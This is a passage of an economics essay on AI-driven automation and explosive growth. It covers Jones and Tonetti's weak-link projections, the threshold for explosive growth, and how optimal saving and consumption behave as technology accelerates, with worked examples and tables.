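### Two projections and three endings

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add research. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas. Ideas make people slightly better at their tasks and machines much better, so firms automate more tasks. Output then rises, and research spending rises with it. Because research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, automating production also automates research. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas become harder to find and set research returns at one third, the lower of the two estimates for the American economy in the previous section.

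They run the model with two sets of numbers. In the first, machines keep the lead of 3.6 points a year that they had in private business. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. For each set they consider three possible endings:

- Machines eventually do every task. Capital's share rises to 100 percent, production takes the AK form with an improving A, and growth explodes.
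- People must always do some tasks, 3 percent of them in the simulations. Capital's share falls to zero, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which the model sets at 0.5 percent a year.
- The fraction of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Capital's share settles at about 36 percent, and growth may or may not explode.

| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve like computers |
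|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person in 2020 | 2.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes in the distant future | Infinite income before 2060 |
| Human tasks shrink towards zero | Growth rises slowly towards 19 percent a year | Infinite income before 2060 |
| People always do 3 percent of tasks | Growth falls to 0.5 percent a year | Income stays finite |

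In the first projection, growth accelerates so slowly that the three endings look the same for the next 75 years. Jones and Tonetti write that growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, although their simulated path appears to pass that level around 2060. In 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would be with constant growth. In the second projection, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040.

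Later versions of the model project somewhat faster growth. In Jones's slides from May 2026, the first projection reaches 3.0 percent, up from 2.9 in the March draft. The second, which he now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", rises from 4.7 to 13.0 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique of the model, dates the 13 percent to 2040 and reports that ε is now 0.2.

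The second projection begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the long-run American rate. Its dates therefore show how long a growth explosion would take once the whole economy had begun to behave like the computer industry.

### Why even the explosive case starts slowly

Whether growth explodes when human tasks shrink towards zero depends on the strength of increasing returns, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It has the same role as the loop gain Γ: growth explodes when it is above 1. Suppose that 1 percent more ideas make people θ_L percent more productive at their tasks and machines θ_K percent more productive at theirs. Then

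Φ = (returns to research) × [θ_L + θ_K × capital's share / labour's share].

The ratio of capital's share to labour's share accounts for both the weight of machines in the economy and the extra capital that people accumulate as output rises. At capital's long-run share of about 36 percent, the ratio is 0.57. In both projections, θ_L is 0.5. In the first, θ_K is 4.13, so Φ is (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13)/3, or 0.95. In the second, θ_K is 9.96, so Φ is 2.06.

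A Φ of 0.95 is very close to the threshold of 1. If capital's long-run share were 38 percent and nothing else changed, Φ would exceed 1 and the first projection would also end in an explosion. When Φ is below 1, income per person ultimately grows at Φ·n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If n is 1 percent, income per person eventually grows 19 percent a year with a Φ of 0.95, but only 9 percent with a Φ of 0.90. The data cannot distinguish such values, so the first projection is a poor guide to the very long run. Its forecast for the next few decades is more robust, because growth changes slowly on either side of the threshold.

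The second projection is far above the threshold and still takes about 40 years to reach infinity. The blow-up formula for a single equation, 1/[(p − 1)·g₀], would give 23 years if Φ replaced p and initial growth were 4.2 percent. The projection takes longer because the weak links take time to automate. While capital's share is stable, income per person grows at roughly the rate at which people improve plus x/(1 − ε), where x is again the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At ε = 0.3, growth of 10 percent a year requires machines to take over 6.7 percent of the remaining tasks annually, about four times the historical rate, and growth of 30 percent requires more than 20 percent. Ideas have to accumulate before automation can go that fast, and until then the shrinking set of human tasks holds growth down.

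### Could the weak links give way sooner?

Much depends on ε, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3 based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. One review of many such studies found an average of 0.3, and two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These figures should be higher than the elasticity between tasks, because firms respond to higher wages partly by automating more tasks. This argument is reasonable, and the falling income share of computers supports it, but ε could still be 0.5, in which case perfect automation of cognitive work would add 50 percent to output instead of 19. The estimates also describe an economy in which machines could do only some of the work, so they are weak evidence of how customers and firms would behave if most services became almost free.

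The blog Bayesian Investor argues that the dispute over the elasticity ε is largely irrelevant, since a low elasticity ties growth to slowly improving people only while the remaining tasks need them. Once robots can do general physical work, the weak links become things like energy, which limit growth much less at first. The blog's author expects such robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He believes the model would produce the same forecast if it used his dates for automation.

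He argues that the past trend will not hold. The industry data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI systems could have had much effect. Earlier machines also each did one kind of task, whereas AI systems can now transfer what they learn from one task to another. His main evidence is a series of measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which shows AI completing longer and longer tasks. This is good evidence that cognitive work could be automated much faster than 1.7 percent a year. He conjectures that the same is true of physical work, and cites two papers on teaching robots to handle objects in support.

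Jones and Tonetti include the second projection because AI may break with the past, and they expect reality to fall between the two. They think people will keep doing tasks such as comforting a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class for at least several decades. Jones adds that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the robot car races of 2005, and that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. These precedents are weaker evidence if a single system can learn many jobs, because each job would no longer need its own decades of engineering. But a general-purpose robot would still need factories, maintenance and customers' trust.

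Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task at once, although inventors have the strongest incentive to work on the tasks that hold everything else back. This omission is real, and it makes the projections too slow if research can find a way around the bottlenecks. Baumol's cost disease suggests some caution, however. For more than half a century, expensive services have offered large rewards to anyone who could automate them, and many have stayed expensive. Because those rewards are not new, the outcome depends on whether AI makes the tasks easier to automate.

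Coey also suggests that AI may change the returns to research by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. Φ is proportional to those returns, so even a modest change would matter. Raising them from one third to three fifths, the higher estimate for the American economy, would lift Φ in the first projection from 0.95 to 1.7. Adding "digital workers" to the model, as he also proposes, would make less difference, because they can do only the tasks that AI has mastered, and the infinite-automation formula already allows for an unlimited supply of that work.

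Another objection is that Jones and Tonetti's list of tasks is the same every year. They treat new technology as a new way of doing an old task: farmers till the soil with their hands, then with an ox and a plough, and then with a satellite-guided tractor. But firms also reorganise. An online shop, for example, needs no one behind a counter, so it did not have to build a robot to stand there. According to *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the American think tank EIG, the remaining parts of a job may change once machines take over the others, and firms may combine them in new ways. If a firm can remove the need for a bottleneck task, output rises as if a machine had learned to do that task perfectly. New tasks that only people can do can also appear, and in a model where tasks are complements, each additional essential task is another potential weak link.

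Davidson and colleagues found with their network model that growth can explode even if some tasks always need people. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts that model with Jones and Tonetti's, but the two are more alike than the contrast suggests. In Jones and Tonetti's second projection, income also becomes infinite while people still do some tasks, as long as the share of tasks they do keeps shrinking towards zero. Only a fixed minimum of human tasks keeps income finite in every version.

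AI progress during 2026 is mainly relevant to how fast cognitive tasks can be automated. Jones accepts that AI agents may do most programming within a decade, and notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than any human on a two-hour coding exam set by its developer, Anthropic. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (ε) is 0.3, even perfect software directly adds less than 1 percent to output. Any larger effect would have to come through research, with software helping people invent machines for the remaining tasks.

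## How saving and consumption respond to accelerating technology

Most models of explosive growth fix the share of output that people save, but automation would change the return on saving. In the earlier example of full automation, a year's output equals 32.5 percent of the capital stock, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. When capital earns a third of income, its owners receive a net return of about 5.8 percent. Once machines do all the work, the owners receive all the output, and the net return rises to 27.5 percent. People might then save more because saving earns a higher return, or less because they will be rich anyway.

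Which effect is larger depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The calculations below combine the Euler equation with Y = AK. They assume a constant population of identical savers who plan for an infinite future and correctly foresee how technology will change.

### Saving when technology is constant

The net return is A − δ, so the Euler equation makes consumption grow at

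(A − δ − ρ)/η.

Capital grows at A − δ − C/K, since whatever people do not consume or use to replace worn-out machines becomes new capital. Capital and output grow at the same rate as consumption if

C/K = [ρ + (η − 1)(A − δ)]/η.

If η is 2, ρ is 1 percent and δ is 5 percent, a net return of 10 percent makes consumption grow by 4.5 percent a year. Consumption is then 5.5 percent of the capital stock and output is 15 percent, so people save 63 percent of output. With a net return of 40 percent, consumption grows by 19.5 percent a year and people save 54 percent of output. Excluding the saving that only replaces worn-out machines, people save 45 percent of their net income in the first case and 49 percent in the second. Quadrupling the return thus more than quadruples growth but hardly changes the share of net income that people save.

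The best plan requires an exact starting level of consumption. Jensen and Lehmijoki (2013), in *Solutions and Phase Portraits of Endogenous Growth Models with Optimal Saving*, show that starting above this level exhausts the capital stock, while starting below it builds up capital that nobody ever uses. Suppose the return on capital is 10 percent, the best plan starts with people consuming 5.5 percent of their capital, and consumption then follows the Euler equation. If people start at 6 percent instead, their capital runs out after 45 years. If they start at 5 percent, consumption still grows by 4.5 percent a year, but capital growth approaches 10 percent and almost all income eventually goes into saving.

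A best plan also requires lifetime utility to be finite. Utility at each date is proportional to C^(1−η), which changes at (1 − η) times the growth rate of consumption, while impatience reduces its weight by ρ a year. The total is therefore finite only if

ρ > (1 − η)·(A − δ − ρ)/η,

which simplifies to ρ > (1 − η)(A − δ). Any positive ρ satisfies this when η is 1 or more. When η is 0.5 and ρ is 1 percent, the net return has to stay below 2 percent. At an η of 0.9 it has to stay below 10 percent.

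Jensen and Lehmijoki's results also cover machines that are imperfect substitutes for people, as long as ε is above 1. The minimum output per unit of capital then replaces A in the long run. In the earlier example with ε at 2 and A at 3, savers with an η of 2 and a ρ of 1 percent would eventually save 56 percent of output, and consumption would grow 13.7 percent a year.

### Saving when technology keeps improving

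If A grows at a constant rate g and the saving rate is fixed, a Type I explosion occurs. Trammell and Korinek ask whether people could prevent it by saving less and less as they get richer, and find that they would not choose to if η is constant.

Their argument uses the cumulative return R(t), the value at date t of one unit invested at date 0 with all proceeds reinvested. Leaving out depreciation,

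R(t) = exp[(A₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

This is double-exponential. Applying the Euler equation over the whole period gives

C(t)/C(0) = e^(−ρt/η)·R(t)^(1/η).

Raising R to the power 1/η divides its exponent by η. If η is 2, the exponent is halved but still grows exponentially, so consumption is still double-exponential. Impatience and depreciation don't change this, because the amounts they subtract from the exponent grow only in proportion to time. The conclusion also holds if η varies but never exceeds some limit. Consumption growth could stay bounded only if η rose without limit, and fast enough, as people became richer.

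This shows how consumption grows along a best plan, but not whether people can afford such a plan. For that we need the ratio of consumption to capital. Subtracting capital growth from consumption growth gives

growth rate of C/K = C/K − v, with v = [ρ + (η − 1)(A − δ)]/η.

With constant A, the best plan keeps C/K equal to v. When A changes, the plan has to allow for all future values of v:

K/C at date t = ∫ exp(−∫ v du) ds.

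The outer integral runs over dates s from t to infinity, and the inner one from t to s. The right-hand side is the cost today of one unit of current consumption plus all the later consumption that the Euler equation implies for it. People can afford the plan only if this cost is finite. As A rises, v goes to infinity if η is above 1, stays at ρ if η equals 1, and goes to minus infinity if η is below 1.

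When η is above 1, the cost is finite and C/K stays close to v, slightly above it by about g. Once A is large, ρ, δ and g hardly matter, so consumption approaches (η − 1)/η of output and the saving share approaches

1/η.

The table applies this to the example economy, where A starts at 0.325 and grows by 1 percent a year, δ is 5 percent and ρ is 1 percent. In the last row, people always save a fifth of output, as assumed earlier.

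| | Saving share at automation | Saving share 50 years later | Saving share in the long run | Consumption growth at automation | Consumption growth 50 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 2 | 53% | 52% | 50% | 13.3% | 24% |
| η = 3 | 39% | 37% | 33% | 8.8% | 16% |
| η = 5 | 28% | 25% | 20% | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| Fixed saving share | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2.5% | 6.7% |

The saving share changes little over time in each row, so a fixed rate is a good approximation in the long run. But the appropriate rate is 1/η, and today's rate of about a fifth matches it only if η is 5. If η is 2, growth reaches 30 percent a year after 71 years, but saving only 20 percent delays this to 165 years.

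Faster growth requires people to consume less at first. If they consumed 80 percent of output before automation and have an η of 2, they cut their consumption by 41 percent on the day machines take over. After about five years, they consume more than they would have if they had kept saving a fifth of output. Nobody has seen a whole population choose to cut its spending this sharply, and the prediction relies on the strong assumptions that automation arrives overnight and that factories can switch at once from making consumer goods to making machines. If either change took years, saving would rise more gradually. The long-run saving rate of 1/η does not depend on how quickly automation arrives.

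### Logarithmic utility

At η = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption and v equals ρ whatever happens to technology. A higher return makes people richer and makes waiting more rewarding, and the two effects cancel exactly. The best plan is

C = ρK.

Output is AK, so consumption's share of output is ρ/A, which falls towards zero as technology improves. In the example economy it is 3.1 percent at automation, 1.9 percent after 50 years and 1.1 percent after 100. Consumption still grows with capital, by 26.5 percent a year at first and 82 percent a year after a century.

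Lifetime utility may be infinite in this case. The logarithm of consumption grows like e^(gt), while impatience gives it a weight of e^(−ρt), so the total is finite only if g is below ρ. With both at 1 percent, as in the example, the total is infinite. Many different plans then have infinite totals, so lifetime utility cannot be used to rank them.

When η is 1, the saving decision is still meaningful even if lifetime utility is infinite, because plans can be ranked by the overtaking criterion. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, describes this criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker introduced in 1965. One plan ranks above another if its running total of utility eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. With η equal to 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, which is the sum of a term that depends on technology and a term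 that depends on how much people save. The technology term is the same for every plan, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The remaining difference is finite, and C = ρK ranks above every alternative.

### Why no best plan exists when η is below 1

When η is below 1 and A is constant, a best plan exists only if ρ exceeds (1 − η)(A − δ). If A grows without limit, that expression eventually exceeds any ρ. People then gain by postponing consumption, because the return on saving raises the amount they can consume faster than impatience and falling marginal utility reduce its value. But if they postpone it forever, they consume nothing, so no best plan exists.

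If people want consumption to grow faster than their savings can, they consume almost nothing at first when their planning horizon is long. For example, suppose the net return is constant at 10 percent, η is 0.5 and ρ is 1 percent. The Euler equation then calls for consumption to grow by 18 percent a year, faster than savings can grow. People who plan to use up their capital in 10 years start by consuming 6.5 percent of it a year. With a 50-year horizon they start at 0.15 percent, and with a 100-year horizon at 0.003 percent. Magill (1981) found the same pattern in *On a Class of Variational Problems Arising in Mathematical Economics*. As the horizon lengthens, consumption at the final date goes to infinity and consumption at every earlier date falls to zero. Magill describes the limit of these plans as "the worst possible path", since people accumulate capital and never benefit from it.

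Magill's condition for a best plan is that ρ plus η times the economy's fastest possible growth rate must exceed that growth rate. The sum is the rate at which people would discount an additional unit of later consumption if consumption grew that fast. In the AK model, the fastest possible growth rate is A − δ, which people reach by saving everything, so Magill's condition is the same as Jensen and Lehmijoki's.

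The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1965 that an ordinary growth model without technical progress may have no best plan if people care equally about everyone who will ever live and the population grows exponentially. Shiell explains that a future generation could enjoy a burst of consumption by running down the capital stock, and that waiting always allows more people to take part. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". With accelerating technology, the reason to delay is instead that machines will produce more goods later.

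Shiell rules out the splurge by allowing only plans in which consumption never falls. In Koopmans's model this restores a best plan, because diminishing returns limit the consumption per person that the economy can sustain. The rule does not help in the AK model, where people could save everything until some date and then live forever on the net return from their capital, without ever reducing consumption. If ρ is below (1 − η)(A − δ), lifetime utility grows without limit as that date is postponed.

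Steady technical progress causes much less trouble than acceleration. Economists studied it in the 1960s, in papers such as Mirrlees's *Optimum Growth when Technology is Changing* (1967) and Brock and Gale's *Optimal growth under factor augmenting progress* (1969). According to HET Website's *Optimal Growth*, Mirrlees showed that when technology makes workers more productive at a constant rate, economists can measure capital and consumption per unit of effective labour and solve almost the same problem as without progress. Consumption per person then grows at a constant rate in the long run. With population again constant, lifetime utility is finite if ρ exceeds (1 − η) times that rate. At 2 percent growth and an η of 0.5, ρ must exceed 1 percent. If automation raised growth to a steady 20 percent, as in the earlier example where natural resources earn 5 percent of income, ρ would have to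 exceed 10 percent.

Magill also proved a more general theorem that does not require a constant growth rate. Roughly, a best plan exists if the discounted sum of utility from the largest output the economy could produce at each date is finite, and if the economy can also avoid total utility of minus infinity. This confirms the results above for an AK economy with growing A, where a best plan exists when η is above 1, or when η equals 1 and g is below ρ.

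When η is below 1, the model therefore needs another assumption, such as a limited planning horizon or a ceiling on A, before it can predict saving. It does not by itself predict that people will give up nearly all consumption to build machines. With a ceiling on A, a best plan exists if ρ exceeds (1 − η) times the highest net return.

### Consumption in a finite-time singularity

In a Type II explosion, the return on capital goes to infinity at the blow-up date T. Suppose that near this date it is approximately κ/(T − t), where κ is a positive constant. The cumulative return is then proportional to (T − t)^(−κ), and the Euler equation gives

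C ∝ (T − t)^(−κ/η).

Consumption becomes infinite at T for every finite constant η. A higher η only flattens the path before T. If κ is 3, each tenfold reduction in the time remaining multiplies consumption by 32 when η is 2, by 4 when η is 5 and by 2 when η is 10. Impatience does not affect whether consumption diverges, because it reduces consumption by only a finite factor over a finite period.

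The exact form of the return is not essential either. If people consumed nothing, capital would grow as fast as the cumulative return, so it can never grow faster than that. If capital becomes infinite at T, the cumulative return must also become infinite, and so must any positive power of it.

That still leaves the question of whether people would save enough to reach the singularity. Dixit, Mirrlees and Stern (1975), in *Optimum Saving with Economies of Scale*, studied this for people who have no impatience and an η above 1, so that utility has a ceiling. The best plan minimises the total amount by which utility falls short of that ceiling. Each further unit of capital takes 1/(Y − C) years to accumulate, and during that time the yearly shortfall is proportional to C^(1−η). Higher consumption reduces the yearly shortfall but makes it last longer. The product of the two is smallest when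 people save exactly

1/η

of output. Frank Ramsey had derived this kind of rule for continuous investment, and Dixit and colleagues found that it still holds when people have to invest in large lumps. It does not depend on the production function, so an approaching singularity does not change the saving share.

In their model, output per unit invested rises without limit as investments get larger. The best plan then raises output by the same percentage with each investment, while the waits between investments become shorter. Suppose that η is 2 and that doubling the size of an investment quadruples what it adds to output. In the solution to their equations for this case, each investment raises output by 72 percent, and each wait is 76 percent as long as the one before. The infinite sequence of investments therefore takes only 4.2 times as long as the first wait. Output becomes infinite at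 the end of that time, yet the shortfall in utility adds up to a finite total, so a best plan exists. Dixit and colleagues are wary of production functions in which output per unit of investment has no upper limit, and they show that output stays finite at every date if there is one.

A higher saving share brings the singularity sooner. Suppose technology improves with the square root of the capital stock, so that output is proportional to K^1.5. Suppose also that output starts at 0.325 times the capital stock and that there is no depreciation or impatience. If people save 1/η of output, the earlier blow-up formula gives a singularity after 12 years when η is 2 and after 31 years when η is 5.

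This calculation assumes that people save as much as is best for everyone together. Individual savers receive what their own machines produce, but not the benefit to others when those machines improve technology. If they consider only their own return, they save a share 1/(1.5η) of output, which is a third instead of half when η is 2. In this example the singularity still occurs, but after 18 years rather than 12 when η is 2, and after 46 rather than 31 when η is 5.

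### When savers differ

All these results assume identical savers. In reality, some people own far more capital than others, and automation would shift income towards them. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Andrew Berg and colleagues, who emphasise that people living mainly on wages currently save a smaller share of their income than those living mainly on capital. If this difference persisted, automation would raise total saving even if nobody changed their behaviour. Suppose workers save 10 percent of their income and owners save 40 percent. When capital earns a third of income, the economy saves 20 percent. Once capital earns all income, the economy saves 40 percent, and growth in the example economy starts at 9 percent instead of 2.5 percent.

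Differences among the owners have a similar effect. At a net return of 40 percent and a ρ of 1 percent, the wealth of people with an η of 2 grows by 19.5 percent a year, and that of people with an η of 3 by 13 percent. The ratio of the first group's wealth to the second's doubles about every 11 years, and faster as returns rise. The economy's saving share therefore moves over time towards that of the savers with the lowest η. Differences in impatience matter less. With η at 2, the wealth of people whose ρ is 1 percent grows only 1 percentage point a year faster than that of people whose ρ is 3 percent, whatever the return.

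Income could also shift towards people who save little. Trammell and Korinek mention several models, by Jeffrey Sachs, Laurence Kotlikoff and others, in which retirees with high discount rates hold most of the capital. Their general argument about consumption growth is less convincing here, because it relies on an investor who reinvests forever. If people instead save only from their wages while young and spend everything they own in retirement, the next generation's capital is only what young workers put aside. If machines are also perfect substitutes for people, accumulating more of them does not raise wages, so capital stops growing however high the return is. Output then grows only as fast as A, and the Type I explosion does not happen.

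This outcome requires almost everyone to spend all their wealth before they die. Suppose a minority with an η of 2 and a ρ of 1 percent owns 10 percent of the capital at full automation and passes its wealth on. In the example economy, its capital would equal everyone else's in about 16 years if the others' capital stayed constant. From then on, the economy would increasingly behave as if the minority were its only savers. Differences between savers can therefore delay accelerating growth by decades, but they can stop it only if no group, however small, keeps reinvesting across generations.

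## Whether consumption can keep growing at a constant rate

With a constant η, consumption accelerates whenever technology does. But people may become less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer, and consumer goods may need human labour even after machines can build machines. Either could keep consumption growing at a steady rate while technology accelerates. Official statistics could also show steady growth while the output of every existing good explodes.

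### How quickly η would have to rise

Trammell and Korinek note that consumption growth stays bounded only if η goes to infinity "sufficiently quickly" as people get richer. The Euler equation shows how quickly that is in the AK economy with A growing at rate g. Consumption grows at (A − δ − ρ)/η, and once A is large, this rate can stay constant only if η also grows at rate g. If η is proportional to c^q, it grows q times as fast as consumption, so consumption has to grow at

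g/q.

If g is 1 percent, consumption can grow steadily at 2 percent only if q is one half, meaning that η doubles whenever consumption quadruples.

If η is proportional to log c, it rises too slowly to keep consumption growth constant. The Euler equation then makes log c times its yearly increase proportional to A. The square of log c therefore grows in proportion to A, so log c grows at g/2. Consumption still grows double-exponentially, and its growth rate still rises without limit, but half as fast as before.

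| η is proportional to | Long-run growth of consumption | Capital in the long run | Long-run saving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant (with η above 1) | Accelerates; the growth rate itself grows at g | Accelerates | 1/η |
| log c | Accelerates; the growth rate itself grows at g/2 | Accelerates | Zero |
| √c | 2g | Grows at g | Zero |
| c | g | Constant | Zero |
| c² | g/2 | Shrinks at g/2 | Zero |

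In the last three rows, saving only has to replace worn-out machines and cover a fixed percentage change in the capital stock. Output per machine keeps rising, so the required saving is a shrinking share of output.

The case η = a·c corresponds to exponential utility, u(c) = −e^(−ac)/a. The Euler equation then sets the amount by which consumption rises each year, instead of the percentage:

dc/dt = (r − ρ)/a

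Roulleau-Pasdeloup (2026), in *An Arbitrarily Precise Global Closed Form Approximation for the Neoclassical Growth Model*, uses this utility function in a growth model with constant technology and finds that the model has no balanced growth path. In an AK economy where A grows at rate g, however, the yearly increases in consumption grow at rate g too, and consumption approaches A/(a·g). Since people eventually consume almost everything they produce, capital per person settles near

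1/(a·g).

From then on, output grows only because each machine produces more.

The economy takes a long time to get there. In the example economy from the previous section, A starts at 0.325 and grows by 1 percent a year. If a is set so that η is 2 at the level of consumption before automation, 80 percent of output, consumption drops to 51 percent of output and then grows, at first by 21 percent a year. Growth slows to 4 percent after 25 years, 2.5 percent after 50 and 1.6 percent after 100. The saving share falls from 49 percent to 12 percent after 50 years and 6 percent after 100. With η fixed at 2, consumption would be growing by 24 percent a year after 50 years.

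### A rising η can prevent a singularity

Rising η also affects whether a Type II explosion happens at all, because an explosion requires people to save enough. In the model by Dixit and colleagues, the best plan for savers without impatience is to save an amount equal to the shortfall of utility from its ceiling divided by the marginal utility of consumption. With a constant η, this is a fixed share of output. With exponential utility, it is 1/a units of output a year, however large output becomes, so capital grows by the same amount every year. In the earlier example, where output is proportional to K^1.5, output therefore stays finite at every date.

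If η rises as c^q, saving becomes roughly proportional to Y^(1−q), so the yearly increase in capital is proportional to K^(1.5(1−q)). The singularity occurs only if this exponent exceeds 1, which requires q to be below one third. A preference that only slows consumption growth when technology improves at a steady rate can therefore prevent a singularity that depends on investment.

If something else, such as research that a government paid for regardless, drove the return on capital to infinity at a finite date, consumption would still become infinite. But under exponential utility, each tenfold reduction in the time remaining before that date would add a fixed amount to consumption instead of multiplying it.

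### Whether η rises as people get richer

Economists usually estimate the EIS by comparing consumption growth with the real return on an asset. If consumption grows half a percentage point faster when the return is one point higher, the EIS is 0.5 and η is 2. *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek, Horvath and colleagues, 2013) collects 2,735 estimates from 169 studies, with a mean of 0.5. Among the six countries with the most estimates, the average ranges from 0.1 in Sweden to 0.9 in Japan, and is 0.6 in the United States.

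The true figure is probably lower. Havranek (2015), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, finds that researchers discard negative and insignificant estimates too often, which raises the mean estimate by about 0.5, as much as the mean itself. The Federal Reserve working paper *Do Households Substitute Intertemporally?* examines ten kinds of economic shock, some of which caused large, lasting changes in real interest rates, and finds no evidence that households shifted the timing of their consumption. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) also finds low values. However, Marencak and Nghiem (2024), in *Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution in the Euro Area*, use a consumer survey and get 0.7 to 0.8.

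These disagreements matter for the speed of growth, but a low EIS does not keep growth constant. Constant growth requires the EIS to keep falling as people get richer, and most of the evidence points the other way:

- Havranek and colleagues find a higher EIS in richer countries. Studies of rich households or asset holders report values 0.21 higher on average.
- *Wealth-varying intertemporal elasticities of substitution*, which estimates a model in which the EIS rises with wealth, finds economically significant differences between poor and rich households in India, and also between India and the United States.
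- Vissing-Jorgensen, in *Limited Asset Market Participation and the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, estimates 0.3 to 0.4 for American stockholders and 0.8 to 1 for bondholders, and finds that the EIS differs considerably between people who own such assets and people who do not.

The euro-area survey is a partial exception, because its estimates of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) are lower in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands than in France, Spain and Italy.

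Extending the upward trend very far would be a mistake. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, takes cross-country results to imply that the EIS rises by about 0.13 each time income doubles. Starting from 0.6, the EIS would pass 1 after about three doublings. η would then be below 1, and with A growing without limit, no best plan for saving would exist. But the trend is usually explained by the fact that poor people spend much of their income on food and other necessities, which they cannot postpone. On that explanation, further growth hardly changes the EIS once people consume many times what they need.

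The behaviour of the very rich is a more direct test, because they already consume at levels that most people would reach only after a long period of growth. Suppose the return on saving is 5 percent, ρ is 1 percent, and exponential utility gives an η of 2 to someone who consumes $50,000 a year. That person saves $20,000 a year, and so does someone with the same utility function who consumes $50 million a year. The rich actually save far more. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) cites a 2000 study in which Carroll found that the saving rates of the ultra-wealthy are much too high to come from a wish to smooth consumption.

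Carroll's explanation is that people value wealth itself, for instance for status or power. Consumption would then no longer track output. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) shows that as people with such preferences get richer, the share they spend of each addition to their wealth may fall toward zero, with consumption following a power of wealth. If the same held in an AK economy, consumption would grow more slowly than capital but would still accelerate as capital did.

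Historical evidence also counts against a steep rise in η. If American consumption per person has risen 17-fold since 1870, as output has, and η rose in proportion to it, the Euler equation implies that the gap between the return on saving and people's impatience also widened 17-fold, so a gap of 4 percentage points today would have been about a quarter of a point in 1870. If η rose only with the square root of consumption (q at one half), the gap in 1870 would have been about 1 point. Neither fits well with the lack of a long-run trend in the return on capital.

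None of this evidence covers consumption at hundreds of times today's level, and satiation is a good reason to expect η to rise eventually if the list of goods stays the same. Trammell and Jones (2026) point out in *When GDP Misleads* that an infinite number of apples or iPhones on a given day would not make anyone infinitely happy, and that more spending may be worth almost nothing to Bill Gates. They also mention Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died in 1836 of an infection that medicine could not yet cure. New goods such as antibiotics give people something else worth buying, which may be why η has not risen so far.

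Steady growth would also require nearly everyone's η to rise, because savers whose η stays low would gradually accumulate most of the capital. People already differ widely. *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences* estimates a median EIS of 0.50 among Swedish households but a mean of 0.96, which implies that some have an EIS far above 1.

### When consumer goods still need labour

Consumption can also grow steadily if machines build machines unaided but cannot make consumer goods without people. In *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, the economist Sergio Rebelo showed why growth can last in such an economy. It is enough that people can produce a "core" of capital goods without land or any other input they cannot accumulate, even if the rest of the economy depends on such inputs.

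How much consumers gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, between machines and labour in making consumer goods. Suppose machines in the consumer industries multiply by 30 percent a year, workers' productivity rises by 2 percent a year, and machines start with a third of the income in those industries. With all rates compounding continuously, consumption grows as follows:

| Elasticity in consumer goods (ε) | Consumption after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Long-run growth |
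|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2% |
| 1 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 290 | 11.3% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 56 | 365,000 | 30% |

Consumption initially grows by 11.3 percent a year in all three cases. With ε at 0.5, its growth soon falls towards 2 percent, the rate at which workers' productivity grows, and additional machines contribute almost nothing. Even if the number of machines then grew faster every year, consumption would still grow by 2 percent. In this case, a constant growth rate requires only complementary inputs and steady growth in workers' productivity, with no special assumption about η.

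Saving does not change this result, because savers care about their return in consumer goods. At A = 0.325 and 5 percent depreciation, a machine yields a net 27.5 percent a year in new machines. But with ρ at 1 percent, η at 2 and consumption growing by 2 percent, the Euler equation requires a return of only 5 percent in consumer goods. The price of machines therefore falls by 22.5 percent a year relative to consumer goods, which accounts for the difference between the two returns. An economy could have an enormous boom in machinery while its interest rate and consumption growth remain ordinary.

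The Cobb-Douglas case (ε = 1) does not keep growth constant when A rises. Machine prices fall more slowly there, by 1 − α times the growth of the machine stock. If workers' productivity is constant, combining this with the Euler equation gives consumption growth of

α(A − δ − ρ)/(1 − α + αη).

With α at one third and η at 2, this rate is 6.6 percent at first, about half the rate in an economy where machines make everything. It rises without limit as A rises. Labour still keeps a constant share, 1 − α, of income from consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek compare this case to recent decades, in which manufacturing has used more capital while consumer services have sustained demand for workers. They set the case aside because it holds only when ε is exactly 1.

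The complementary case is harder to dismiss. It requires an essential human contribution, as in the weak-link models, but consumers' tastes may be what makes it essential. Trammell and Korinek cite Anton Korinek's conjecture that people will stay in demand for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, where customers care that a human is involved. Better machines would not remove that requirement. Whether it limits total consumption depends on how readily people would buy machine-made goods instead. If they regard a good machine-made film as a fair substitute for live theatre, ε is above 1 and machine production eventually dominates.

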